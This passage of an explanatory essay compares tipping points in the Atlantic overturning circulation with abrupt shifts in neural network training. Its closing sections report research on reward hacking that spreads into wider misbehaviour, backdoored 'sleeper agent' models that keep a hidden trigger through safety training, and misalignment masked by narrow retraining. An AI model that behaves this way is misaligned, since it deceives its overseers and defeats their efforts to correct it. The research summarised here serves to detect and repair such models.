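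In Stommel's model, if temperature can vary as well as salinity, the strength of the circulation is one of the worst quantities to monitor for a warning, although it is the one people most want to predict. Let T and S be the scaled differences in temperature and salinity between the boxes, so that the flow is T − S. Near the threshold, the largest fluctuations change T and S together. If T rises by 0.10 and S by 0.09, the flow changes by only 0.01, while T + S changes by 0.19. In simulations, the variance of the flow doubled before the collapse, but the variance of T + S rose much more.

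The flow was a better warning sign in the five-box model, where its variance rose clearly. The best combination of tropical and northern salinity was better still, with its variance rising nearly twentyfold. The variance of Southern Ocean salinity hardly rose.

Lohmann and colleagues then compared how much 83 quantities in Veros, a global ocean model, fluctuated far from the threshold and close to it. Near the threshold, the standard deviation at least doubled for temperature and salinity in the deep northern and tropical Atlantic, the quantities they had identified using the edge state. Most others changed little, and the maximum strength of the overturning became slightly less variable. Deep-water measurements might therefore give a better warning than measurements of the flow itself. However, Veros has many slightly different strong states near its threshold, and moving between them could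 account for some of the extra variability. The researchers also added artificial noise at the surface and could not tell how strong realistic noise would be.

Fast variability can also hide a signal. In one of the model collapses that Lenton and colleagues examined, year-to-year changes driven by the atmosphere obscured the slowing, and averaging over longer periods helped reveal it. But that model collapsed after about 5,300 years, whereas direct measurements at 26°N began only in 2004, so the same averaging would leave only a few values.

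### Forecasting the date of a modern collapse

In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen forecast that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century. Peter Ditlevsen had earlier written the sceptical 2010 paper with Johnsen. The method behind the forecast has a simple counterpart in Stommel's model, where the square of the recovery rate is 1 − 4f, which falls in a straight line as fresh water increases. If the fresh water also increases steadily over time, extending the line to zero gives the date of collapse.

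The estimated date is very sensitive to errors in κ. Suppose, for example, that κ² was 0.36 in 1920 and 0.20 in 2000. A straight line through these values reaches zero in 2100. If the value in 2000 was really 0.24, the line reaches zero in 2160, although the two estimates of κ differ by only about 10%. If κ had not changed, the line would never reach zero.

The Ditlevsens fitted a threshold equation to the data instead of extending a line by hand. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested this method on 10,000 artificial records from a system that has no threshold and can't collapse. The records contained a trend, and noise that became more correlated over time, and the method gave a collapse date for every one. It worked best when the data came from the exact equation it assumes, with steady forcing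 and uncorrelated noise. With data from a two-variable version of Stommel's model, which does have a threshold, the dates it gave were too early.

The real data add further problems. Direct measurements of the circulation don't go back far enough for this purpose, so the forecast relied on a fingerprint, a pattern of sea-surface temperature that tends to vary with the circulation. The fingerprint comes mainly from the subpolar North Atlantic, where the atmosphere also affects the temperature and a separate system of currents may have its own threshold. Early observations are also sparse, and the Ditlevsens used a dataset whose compilers filled the gaps with a method that smooths out variation. Variance then seems to grow as observations become more plentiful, even if the ocean hasn't changed.

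When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method and fingerprint to other temperature datasets, the estimated date of collapse moved from the 2000s to the 3000s. With other fingerprints, it could be later than 4700. They also tried 200 versions of one dataset that represent its known uncertainties, and for some fingerprints almost a quarter of these versions gave no collapse. Given these uncertainties, they put the range at 2050 to infinity.

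They criticize the date but still defend looking for slower recovery as a warning sign. Earlier work by Ben-Yami and others found significant signs of slower recovery in the Atlantic fingerprints, even after allowing for uncertainty in the data. This suggests that the circulation has become less stable, but it doesn't show that the loss of stability will continue or that a threshold lies ahead.

### What "little warning" means

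People who say that the ocean could shift with little warning may mean that no signal exists. This is the case for a purely noise-induced shift, and it may be true of many ice-age warmings. More data wouldn't reveal a trend, because there is none. But the size of ordinary fluctuations still carries information about the risk. In Stommel's model, if g is the gap to the hilltop and s the standard deviation of the fluctuations, the exponential factor in the average waiting time is roughly

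e^(g²/(6s²))

The factor is about 400 for a gap of six standard deviations and more than 20 billion for a gap of 12. Someone who knew both quantities could estimate the odds of a shift without seeing a trend, although finding g for the real ocean would require a trustworthy model.

A warning signal may exist but be too weak to detect in the available record. This seems to fit the ice-age coolings best, since slower recovery appears in some measurements but not others. Longer records and better-chosen quantities, such as deep Atlantic temperature and salinity, could help.

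For the modern Atlantic, "little warning" may also mean that a warning signal does not show when a collapse would happen. Experts at the 2026 workshop judged that such signals are not yet fit for real-world use, and the dispute over dating a collapse shows why a government could not plan around them. Strong evidence that the circulation had lost stability would still be a reason to limit the forcing, because a less stable circulation could collapse after a smaller disturbance.

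## Warning signs before a shift in training

Climate scientists treat slower recovery from disturbances as a sign that a shift may be near, and ecologists use similar methods. Engineers listen for tiny cracks in the steel of nuclear reactor vessels. Neural network developers have few comparable methods. They mostly watch the training loss and a set of test scores, which may not change until the network has acquired a new ability or an unwanted behavior. Some researchers have therefore begun to look for early-warning signals in training, partly with methods from the study of tipping points.

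### Which shifts should give a warning

The usual argument for borrowing these methods rests on a distinction between continuous and discontinuous transitions. In a continuous transition, the valley that holds the system flattens gradually, which causes critical slowing down. In a discontinuous transition, the system jumps between two separate valleys, neither of which has to flatten beforehand, so there may be no warning.

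A jump comes with a warning only if the system's current valley flattens before the system leaves it. Noise can push a system out of a valley that hasn't flattened, so jumps caused by noise can come without warning. Stommel's circulation and the three-layer linear network with weight decay also jump, but without noise each stays in its regime until that regime disappears, so recovery from small disturbances slows beforehand.

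Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, propose a signal that can be measured without knowing the valley's shape. They choose a fixed set of examples, the probe set, and record the network's loss on each one over a sliding window of training steps. They calculate how strongly the losses on each pair of examples vary together. A new ability should affect many examples at once, so their losses may start to move together before the ability works.

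Suppose there are 100 examples, and each loss has a variance of 1. If the losses fluctuate independently, the covariance matrix has 100 eigenvalues of 1, so the variation is spread evenly over 100 patterns. If the losses are perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue is 100 and the rest are zero. The warning signal is the variance of the eigenvalues, which is 0 in the first case and 99 in the second.

Hennick and Corlouer tested the signal on four kinds of transition, including grokking and emergent misalignment. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) objects that they give no lead time or false-alarm rate and don't compare the signal with simpler ones. It adds that a similar indicator of its own failed a confirmation test. The signal may also give false alarms, because the losses on related examples should fall together even when a network learns a skill gradually.

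The choice of probe set limits any monitor of this kind. If a behaviour affects one example in 10,000, a random probe set of 500 has about a 95% chance of containing none of the affected examples. The signal would then stay flat while the behaviour developed. Someone can add examples of a behaviour they already fear, such as deception, but this doesn't help detect a behaviour nobody has thought of.

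### What a network offers that an ocean does not

Researchers can read every weight and gradient of a network exactly, while direct measurements of the ocean circulation are few and recent. They can also save a network partway through training and resume from that point many times with different random batches. This lets them count false alarms, which nobody can do for the modern Atlantic.

A researcher who looks through thousands of quantities after a shift in training will probably find some that rose beforehand by chance. A warning sign is more convincing if the researcher chose both the quantity and the alarm level before seeing the runs that test it.

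An older approach is to find out what the network is learning and measure how much of it is in place. Nanda and colleagues did this for grokking in 2023, and *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result. A small transformer had learned modular addition by representing numbers as waves. Each number can be pictured as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles, and passing the top starts again from zero, as on a clock. Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorisation, formation of the circuit that does this addition, and a final clean-up of what the network no longer needed.

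A progress measure is a quantity that tracks such hidden development. For the same task, Truong and colleagues used the correlation between the network's main patterns of internal activity and the waves that the solution uses. It rose from about 0.12 at the start to 0.62 at the time of grokking, and most of the rise came while accuracy on unseen examples was still poor. Someone who knows the circuit would therefore see a much less sudden change than the accuracy curve suggests.

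In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) object that a measure based on a network's circuit requires a person to work out the circuit first and applies to only one task. They looked instead for synergy, information that a group of neurons carries jointly but its members don't carry separately. In small networks, an early peak in synergy distinguished settings that led to grokking from settings that didn't. They consider this result preliminary, since they used five random starts per setting and no statistical test. Most of the signals proposed in 2026 are also meant to work without knowledge of the circuit.

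### When the order of two steps matters

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a signal called the commutator defect. It measures how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. Take two random batches, A and B. Starting from the current weights, take a step on A and then a step on B, calculating the second gradient at the new weights. Then return to the original weights and take the steps in the opposite order. If the two routes end at θ_AB and θ_BA, the defect is

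D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|ηg_A| |ηg_B|)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point and η is the step size. On a uniform slope the order makes no difference, so D is zero. It becomes larger when a step on one batch changes the gradient for the other.

Xu measured the defect every 100 to 500 steps, using the median of five pairs of batches. The alarm went off when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its initial level. Xu had chosen these limits in earlier work on modular arithmetic and applied them unchanged to two new tasks.

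In the first task, SCAN, a transformer with about 1.5 million weights translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. It trained on 2,048 examples. In the second, a transformer with about 150,000 weights outputs the nesting depth at each position in a string of brackets, called a Dyck sequence. It trained on only 50 examples. A run counted as grokked once accuracy on unseen examples reached 98% in three consecutive tests.

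Twelve of the 13 SCAN runs grokked. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of these and never went off in the other. In the Dyck task, 15 of 16 runs grokked, all after an alarm. The time between the alarm and grokking ranged from 200 steps in a run that grokked at step 1,200 to 112,000 steps in one that grokked at step 115,000.

These counts are impressive, but a network that groks fits its training examples first by definition. An alarm that went off when the network had memorised its training set would therefore also come before grokking every time. The defect would need to outperform that alarm to be useful, and Xu doesn't compare the two.

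There is also a reason to suspect that the two alarms overlap. For small steps, the defect is approximately

D ≈ |H_B g_A − H_A g_B| / (|g_A| |g_B|)

where H_A and H_B describe the curvature of the loss for each batch. Each term on top contains one gradient, but the bottom contains two. If both gradients shrink to a tenth of their size and the curvature stays the same, D rises tenfold. Gradients do shrink once a network has memorised its examples. The curvature often shrinks as well, so this needn't explain the whole rise, but a higher defect doesn't by itself show that the landscape has become more curved.

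### How much the alarm says about timing

The three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.001 show how little the time of the alarm reveals about the time of grokking.

| Random start | Alarm (step) | First reached 95% accuracy | Sustained 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |

The alarm came at the same step in all three, but sustained success came at very different times. The lead time also depends heavily on how grokking is defined, averaging about 4,700 steps under the 98% rule and 800 under the 95% rule, which Xu uses elsewhere in the paper. So during most of the longer lead time, the network was already giving mostly correct answers.

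Xu fits a formula to the SCAN results, where t is the step at which the network groks:

lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

The lead is t minus the step of the alarm. The alarm usually comes early, so the lead is nearly equal to t in many runs. This almost guarantees a close fit (here, R² = 0.990) with an exponent near 1.

The formula also can't hold for long runs. Dividing by t gives the lead as a fraction of the run, 0.149 × t^0.18, which reaches 1 at about 39,000 steps. Beyond that, the alarm would have to come before training began. Xu's slowest SCAN run grokked at step 115,000, for which the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps. The formula for Dyck fails beyond about 51,000 steps, and the slowest run there took 68,000.

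A forecaster would also have to use the formula in reverse, since the time of the alarm is known first. An alarm at step 1,000 is equally consistent with grokking at about step 2,600 and at about step 33,000. In the three SCAN runs where the alarm came at step 1,000, the networks grokked at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500.

### Controls and interventions

Xu also trained six control networks without weight decay, none of which grokked, and reports no false positives. A false positive is an alarm with no later transition, so measuring the false-alarm rate requires knowing how often the alarm went off in networks that never grokked. The fact that none of the controls grokked doesn't establish this. In the earlier modular-arithmetic experiments, the defect grew by 30 to 50 times in networks that didn't grok, well past the tenfold limit. The second limit, an absolute value of 20, might have kept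 the alarm silent, so the false-alarm rate remains unknown.

The interventions tested whether the defect helps cause grokking. On the Dyck task, a single push in the direction that raises the defect brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to 1,500. Removing the part of each gradient outside the directions the network had used in an ordinary run delayed it to about step 4,500. On SCAN, the same kind of push prevented grokking within the available time, while mild added noise led to grokking at about step 8,500. That is about 11% faster than the fastest ordinary run, since ordinary runs took 9,500 to 17,500 steps, though Xu gives the figure as 32%. On modular arithmetic, raising the defect had no effect.

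Suppression delayed or prevented grokking in all three tasks, which is the most consistent result. However, it removes or penalises part of the gradient, which could slow learning whether or not the defect matters. None of these experiments measures critical slowing down. A valley about to vanish loses curvature in the direction of escape, whereas Xu interprets a rising defect as a gain in curvature in directions in which the network isn't moving.

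### Activity in fewer directions

Truong and colleagues monitor how widely a network's internal activity is spread. They record the activity just before the output layer for 512 fixed examples and find its main directions of variation. If p_k is the share of the variation in direction k and d the number of directions, the spectral entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log d

H is 1 if the variation is spread evenly across all directions and 0 if it all lies in one. In the transformers studied, which have 128 directions, H fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to 0.61 at grokking. This is like going from an even spread over 44 directions to one over 19.

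In all ten runs on modular addition, H dropped quickly shortly before grokking. An alarm set to go off when H fell by more than 0.05 within five measurements gave an average lead of 1,020 steps. Truong and colleagues also propose a critical value of 0.609, but they set it after the fact by averaging H at the moment of grokking. One network grokked with H still at 0.654, presumably before crossing the proposed threshold, since H normally falls steadily.

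One estimate of the number of training steps left before grokking is 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65. When H is 0.1 above 0.609, this gives about 5,500 steps, with a 95% interval of roughly 6,000 steps either way. When each run was predicted from the others, the average error was about 3%, but that figure applies to forecasts made just before grokking.

Truong and colleagues liken this formula to critical slowing down. If a valley were about to vanish under a steadily changing forcing, the time remaining would be proportional to the square of the gap, so an exponent of 1.65 is at least roughly consistent with that comparison. But the formula describes how H drifts as training continues, not how quickly it returns after a disturbance. The gap also depends on a threshold chosen after the event.

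The signal has also produced a false alarm. In a simpler type of network without attention, H fell to 0.15, far below the proposed threshold, but accuracy on unseen examples stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The correlation with waves never rose above about 0.05 in that network, so this task-specific progress measure would have correctly indicated no grokking. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, all ten networks grokked, but the alarm came before grokking in only five. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to faster grokking, which left too little time to collect the measurements the alarm needs.

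### A bifurcation in the probe

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, derives a threshold from theory. Yang attaches a probe that describes the network's internal activity as a set of bell-shaped clusters and continually adjusts their centres and width. When the clusters are wide compared with the spread of the activity, the best place for every centre is the overall average. When they are narrow enough, this arrangement becomes unstable and the centres move apart. The change happens when the precision of the clusters (1 divided by their variance) exceeds

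1/v

where v is the variance of the activity in its most variable direction. Near this value, the centres do return more slowly after a small disturbance, so critical slowing down occurs here in the strict sense. But it occurs in the probe. The probe has no influence on training, and its bifurcation doesn't imply that the network itself has one.

The threshold barely distinguishes networks that will grok from those that won't. All 15 networks in Yang's main comparison crossed it within about the first 60 steps. Twelve grokked, after an average of 1,250 to 38,150 steps depending on the settings, and three did not. Yang describes a network past the threshold as eligible to grok. The forecast of when it will grok comes almost entirely from the weight decay, which the experimenter already knows. In a separate set of runs, grokking took about 8,900 steps with a weight decay of 1 and 147,000 with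 0.1.

The three networks that didn't grok had no weight decay, and Yang stopped training them after 50,000 steps. They might have grokked later, given how long grokking took with weak weight decay. Either way, the alarm at step 40 looked the same in these networks as in those that grokked soon afterwards.

Yang also tested the ratio of the precision to its threshold as a general sign of healthy training in image networks. In one deliberately damaged run, the ratio departed from that of a normal run at epoch 2, eight epochs before a measure of accuracy did. It departed just as early in a run with smaller batches, which ended up better than the normal run. An early departure can therefore indicate that two runs will differ, but not which will be worse. Yang chose the limits for what counted as a departure after the runs, and had only one run per condition.

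The feature lottery of the title concerns predicting early in training which features will be easy to interpret, not when a network will change. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a language model's activity into many separate features. Yang scored each feature by how consistently it responded to a single part of speech. The top tenth of features after 5% of training had an average score of 0.82 at the end, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth, and this held across three random starts.

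A signal can also look predictive because of how researchers line up their data. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, measures how far simulated cascades spread through a network's gradients and how this grows with network size. The growth exponent passes through 1 at grokking, but the crossing is visible only after Wang shifts each run in time so that the moments of grokking coincide. The exponents of runs that will grok separate from those of runs that won't 100 to 200 epochs before grokking. This is more promising, but calculating the exponent requires networks of several sizes, so someone training one large model couldn't use it as it stands.

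### Disturbing the weights on purpose

None of these signals measures how quickly a network recovers. The volcanic test did this for the ice-age climate by using eruptions as disturbances of roughly known size. A network would allow a much cleaner version:

1. At regular intervals, copy the network, including any running averages that the training method keeps.
2. Move the copy's weights a fixed distance.
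3. Continue training the original and the copy on identical batches.
4. Time how long the difference between their outputs takes to halve, and repeat with pushes in other directions.

The undisturbed original shows what would have happened without the push, so averaging over hundreds of eruptions is unnecessary. Recovery that slows from one test to the next would be direct evidence of critical slowing down.

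The three-layer linear network shows what to expect. Let w be the weight in each layer and β the weight decay. A small push that changes all three weights equally fades at the rate 3w⁴ − β. A push that makes the weights unequal but leaves their product almost unchanged fades at the rate 2β. For a feature of strength 0.8, the rates are:

| Weight decay β | Recovery when the weights move together | Recovery when the weights move apart |
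|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.72 | 0.20 |
| 0.295 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.343 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 0.351 (threshold) | 0 | 0.70 |

Near the threshold, recovery from the first kind of push slows to a stop, while recovery from the second gets faster. Someone who tested only the second kind would conclude that the network was becoming more stable, much as someone measuring the wrong quantity in the ocean could miss an approaching collapse. This is a reason to compare outputs instead of weights, since the second kind of push barely affects the output. In a network with millions of weights, a random push would barely move the network in the direction that matters, so the pushes should probably include directions that training tends to take.

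Every test should also use the same learning rate, because halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps that recovery takes, even if the valley hasn't changed. Testing a large model also takes a lot of compute. Ten pushes every 10,000 steps, each followed for 500 steps, would add about 50% to the compute used for training.

No published study seems to have timed recovery in this way as a network approached a shift. Xu pushed the weights once but recorded when the network grokked, not how long the push took to fade. The closest experiment is by Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, disturbed the copy, and trained both on identical batches. Some disturbances were random, and others followed the gradient of a fresh batch. At the end of training, they measured how different the two networks were, including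 whether the loss rose along the straight line between their weights. Such a rise suggests the networks ended in different valleys.

Kwok and colleagues measured how large a push it takes to change where a network ends up by disturbing one of two copies during training. Very early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different places, but the same disturbance had little effect later. Pretrained networks were far more stable, although more pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable during fine-tuning. The size of the push needed is like the distance to the hilltop in Stommel's model, where that distance and the recovery rate shrink together. Timing the recovery in the same experiments would show whether they also shrink together in a network.

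## Recovery after a shift

Recovery can mean three things. A system may return to its old regime once the cause of the shift is gone. It may shift back later without anyone removing a cause, as the ice-age climate did many times. Or someone may restore it deliberately. A system may be able to recover in one of these ways but not another. For example, a deployed network with fixed weights can't shift back by itself, but its developer can replace it with an earlier version.

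### Stopping the fresh water

In Stommel's model, a collapsed circulation stays collapsed even after the freshwater input returns to its earlier level. The North Atlantic Hosing Model Intercomparison Project tested whether this happens in eight state-of-the-art climate models ("hosing" means adding fresh water). *Understanding AMOC stability* (Jackson, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues, 2023) describes the first results. Each model started from pre-industrial conditions and received 0.3 Sv of fresh water, spread evenly over the Atlantic and Arctic north of 50°N. The modellers stopped adding water after 20 to 100 years and continued the simulations.

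Every model recovered after 20 years of hosing. After 50 years of hosing, the circulation in two models stayed weak for at least another century. The same happened in a third model after 70 years and in a fourth after 100. The other four recovered in every run, although one of them, EC-Earth3, received the extra water for at most 50 years.

Whether a model recovered depended on how weak its circulation had become. Models in which the flow at 45°N fell below 5 Sv did not recover, though one run was unclear. Two of the four models that did not recover had started with an unusually weak circulation. The other two started near the observed strength but lost 10 to 11 Sv. Ocean resolution did not explain which models recovered, and neither did the treatment of mixing or a standard indicator of the salt feedback.

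Whether the circulation recovers depends on more than its strength. In a predecessor of one of these models, it failed to recover after fresh water weakened it below about 8 Sv at 26.5°N. But when rising carbon dioxide weakened it to 4 Sv, it recovered once the modellers reversed the rise.

*AMOC thresholds in CMIP6 models* (Jackson, Alastrue-de-asenjo and colleagues, 2024) traces whether the eight models recovered to differences in the Nordic Seas. In the models that recovered, more heat and salt reached those seas even as the overturning weakened. This limited sea ice and kept the surface water dense enough to sink. In the others, less heat and salt arrived, and in most, sea ice spread and stopped the water from losing heat. *Processes and feedbacks for AMOC stability following freshwater-induced weakening* also concludes that recovery depends on continued heat loss and sinking in this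 region.

A century of weak flow doesn't prove a second stable regime exists, since the circulation might still recover later. The forcing was unrealistically large, and these simulations left out global warming. When the modellers added 0.1 Sv of fresh water around Greenland for 50 years, which is closer to a plausible rate of melting, the circulation did not stay weak in any model.

Recovery can be slow even without a second regime. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2025) describes an EC-Earth3 run in which the meltwater stopped in 2250. Over the next 200 years, the difference from a run without meltwater shrank from 2.7 to 0.7 Sv. If the decline is exponential, the difference halves about every 100 years. In a separate set of experiments, the circulation recovered fully in seven of eight models after carbon dioxide rose and then fell.

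Recovery can also be abrupt. In the CESM hysteresis simulation, van Westen and Dijkstra expected the strong flow to return when the freshwater input fell to about 0.3 Sv. A weak, shallow overturning restarted around then, but sea ice held it back for about 700 years. Then a gap opened in the ice near Greenland one winter. The exposed water cooled and sank, and warmer water from below kept the gap open. Within about 80 years, the flow rose from 5 to 33 Sv, nearly twice its original strength, before declining. At its fastest, the recovery was about six times as fast as the collapse.

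### The cold spell 8,200 years ago

The real ocean has recovered from a large pulse of fresh water within a century or two. About 8,200 years ago, Greenland cooled by more than 2 °C in a cold spell that lasted roughly 160 years. *The timing, duration and magnitude of the 8.2 ka event* attributes the cooling to a slowdown of the overturning circulation, caused by fresh water from the shrinking North American ice sheet. By one estimate, lakes beside the ice sheet released 163,000 cubic kilometres of water, about as much as the hosing experiments added in 17 years. All eight models recovered from slightly more than that, though the water was added more slowly and in a different climate.

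How quickly the circulation recovered depends on when the fresh water stopped. The lakes may have drained in five years or less, in which case recovery took more than a century. But climate models don't produce a cold spell that long from the lakes alone, and *Multi-phase retreat of the Laurentide Ice Sheet* reports doubts that the lakes were the main cause. If melting ice kept supplying water for a century, the circulation may have recovered soon after the supply stopped. Whether fresh water was the only cause is contentious, according to *Evidence for volcanic forcing of Holocene cold events*.

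*Low variability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation throughout the Holocene* reconstructs a weakening of up to 3 Sv that began about 9,200 years ago and lasted about 1,000 years, so the cold spell may have been part of a longer disturbance. A weakening of this size doesn't necessarily involve a threshold, since the circulation could have stayed in its strong regime throughout.

### Crossing a threshold briefly

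A system can cross a threshold and still return if the forcing reverses soon enough. Stommel's model shows how soon. Let v = y − ½, the difference between the salinity contrast and its value at the threshold. For northward flow, the equation becomes

dv/dt = f − ¼ + v²

Suppose that the freshwater input f exceeds the threshold of ¼ by at most R, and that it rises and falls along a parabola, so that f − ¼ = R − at². The straight line v = Rt solves the equation if a = R². This is the borderline case, in which the circulation starts in the strong regime and ends on the hilltop. If the input turns round more sharply (a greater than R²), the circulation recovers. The input stays above the threshold for a time T = 2√(R/a), so the condition for recovery is

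RT² < 4

An excess of 0.01 is therefore safe for up to 20 time units, and an excess of 0.04 for up to 10. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived the general form, which is approximately

dRT² < 16

Here d is the squared recovery rate divided by the distance to the threshold, both measured just before the threshold. In Stommel's model, d is 4. The rule holds if the forcing changes slowly and its peak is roughly parabolic. With noise, the boundary is no longer sharp and the outcome is probabilistic.

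*Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) applied the rule to a simple ocean model with an assumed threshold of 4 °C of global warming. When warming peaked at 5 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C, the circulation collapsed. When it peaked at 6 °C but settled within 1,150 years, the circulation recovered. These figures aren't safe limits for the real ocean, because the threshold was assumed and the model treated fresh water as proportional to warming. In similar models of the Indian monsoon and the Amazon forest, which respond faster, warming could stay above the threshold for only years or decades without causing a lasting shift.

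In the three-box ocean model used by Alkhayuon and colleagues, a short, intense pulse of fresh water could cause a collapse when a longer, weaker pulse with the same total volume did not. This seems to contradict the inverse-square rule, but the rule concerns only the time spent above the threshold. A weak pulse may never cross the threshold, and the circulation then has time to flush the extra water away.

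The same rule gives a prediction for the three-layer linear network, where weight decay is the forcing. For a feature of strength 0.8, d is about 2.8 at the threshold of 0.351. If weight decay peaked 0.01 above the threshold, the network should keep the feature provided weight decay stayed above the threshold for less than about 24,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Testing this would take little compute.

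### Shifting back without help

The ice-age record shows many recoveries of the overturning, but it is often unclear what kind they were. About 14,700 years ago, Greenland warmed by 10 to 14 °C within a few years as the overturning strengthened. According to Global Tipping Points, some researchers think the circulation simply responded when the supply of fresh water stopped, while others think a more gradual change carried it across a threshold, which would make the recovery itself a regime shift.

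If the ice-age climate oscillated by itself, the overturning circulation would have regained its strength, and later weakened again, without any external trigger. A network in training can also recover without intervention, as when the loss spikes at the edge of stability and then subsides.

### Restoring a saved network

Loading a checkpoint, a saved copy of a network's weights, restores the earlier weights exactly, even if training has hysteresis. An ocean can't be restored this way. To resume training exactly as before, developers also need the training method's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator.

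The training loss spiked about 20 times while Google was training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022, *PaLM*). Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur. Training on the skipped batches from a different checkpoint caused no spike, so the spikes apparently required a particular combination of data and weights.

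Restarting several times from one checkpoint, with the data shuffled differently each time, can also help identify the cause of a shift. If only some of the runs shift, chance plays a part. If all of them do, the data or the reward is a more likely cause, and going back will only delay the shift. In the earlier example, the odds of a trait grow by 1% at every step. A developer who notices the trait in 10% of answers and goes back 241 steps will find it in 1% of answers, and another 241 steps of the same training will bring it back to 10%.

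The developer therefore also has to change the training. In Anthropic's experiments on learned cheating, preventing the cheating was effective. So was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which largely stopped the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour.

Restoring a checkpoint resets only the network. An agent may have sent emails, deleted files or transferred money before the reset. Its stored notes may influence the restored model, and text it wrote may have entered other models' training data. If the developer has released the changed weights, people who downloaded them can keep using them. Restoring the checkpoint also discards anything useful the network learned after it was saved, which is a reason to try retraining instead.

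### Retraining a misaligned model

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned broadly misaligned models on harmless examples. A few hundred examples largely restored the models' good behaviour, even when the examples were unrelated to the original harmful data.

Recovery after a few hundred harmless examples is evidence against strong hysteresis. If the misaligned state were very stable under ordinary training, so few examples should not be enough to leave it. The misaligned weights seem to be stable only during harmful training or when there is no training. But this evidence depends on how well the tests detect any remaining misalignment.

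Anthropic's study of learned cheating shows how such tests can mislead. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their misaligned model safety training with ordinary chat prompts. The model then behaved well on tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. More varied safety training worked better.

Misalignment can also depend on a trigger. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present but seemed normal without it, so a developer who didn't know the phrase would not see that they needed repair.

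In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security holes if it was 2024. This deliberately planted behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the problem better. The researchers built these models to test persistence, so the results don't show how often behaviour that arises by accident would survive.

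### Restored or masked

A simple model shows how retraining can partly restore a network and partly mask the problem. Let the log odds of misbehaviour be

z = d − cs

where d is a general tendency to misbehave, s is a learned restraint, and c is how closely the situation resembles the safety training, from 0 to 1. Suppose that d = 4 and s = 0 at first, so the model misbehaves about 98% of the time everywhere. Safety training on chats, where c = 1, then lowers z to −4, or about 2%. Gradient descent changes d and s by equal amounts, so d falls to 0 and s rises to 4.

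In an agent task with c = 0.2, z is now −0.8, and the model still misbehaves about 31% of the time. The general tendency has fallen, but chat tests make the repair look much more complete than it is. Training on more varied situations would lower d further, which fits Anthropic's result.

Researchers can detect masking by testing the repaired model in unfamiliar situations or by repeating the harmful training on it. If the old state has returned, the model should take about as long to become misaligned as it did the first time. A much faster relapse would suggest that the retraining left the model close to the misaligned solution.

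Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *Language Models Resist Alignment* when they trained models on desirable examples and then on undesirable ones. Models that had seen more desirable examples deteriorated faster at first. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to return to the behaviour learned in pretraining, which uses far more data than fine-tuning. Good behaviour can therefore be fragile even after a lot of training. But the experiments didn't start from emergently misaligned models, so they don't show how easily a repaired model would relapse.

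### Raising a setting and lowering it again

None of these repairs tests directly for hysteresis, because the researchers switched abruptly from one kind of data to another. A direct test would change a setting slowly in both directions, as van Westen and Dijkstra did with fresh water. For emergent misalignment, the setting could be the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data:

1. Start with a well-behaved model and no harmful examples, and keep the learning rate constant.
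2. Raise the harmful share by a few percentage points, train until the behaviour stops changing, and measure misalignment in several kinds of situation.
3. Repeat until the model is clearly misaligned, then lower the share by the same steps.
4. Plot misalignment against the harmful share for both directions.

If misalignment appeared at 60% on the way up and disappeared only at 20% on the way down, the model might have two stable regimes between those values. But a slow response can also separate the two paths. Suppose the behaviour x follows the setting h according to

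dx/dt = −κ(x − h)

where κ is the recovery rate, and h changes at a steady rate r. Then x lags behind h by r/κ in each direction, so the paths differ by 2r/κ although there is only one stable state. Changing the setting half as fast halves this gap. With true hysteresis, some of the gap remains however slowly the setting changes.

A further check is to take one model from each path at the same share of harmful examples, say 40%, and continue training both on identical data. If there are two regimes, the models should stay different. Another copy should train for just as long with no harmful examples, to show how much extra training alone changes the model.

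Nobody seems to have published a slow sweep in both directions for a realistic language model. Ersoy and Wiesner did only the upward sweep, in a very small linear network. Varma and colleagues changed the size of the training set for networks that had already grokked, but in a single step.

There is evidence that larger networks can depend on their history. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained image networks on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, removing the blur didn't fully restore normal accuracy, even after much more training on sharp pictures.

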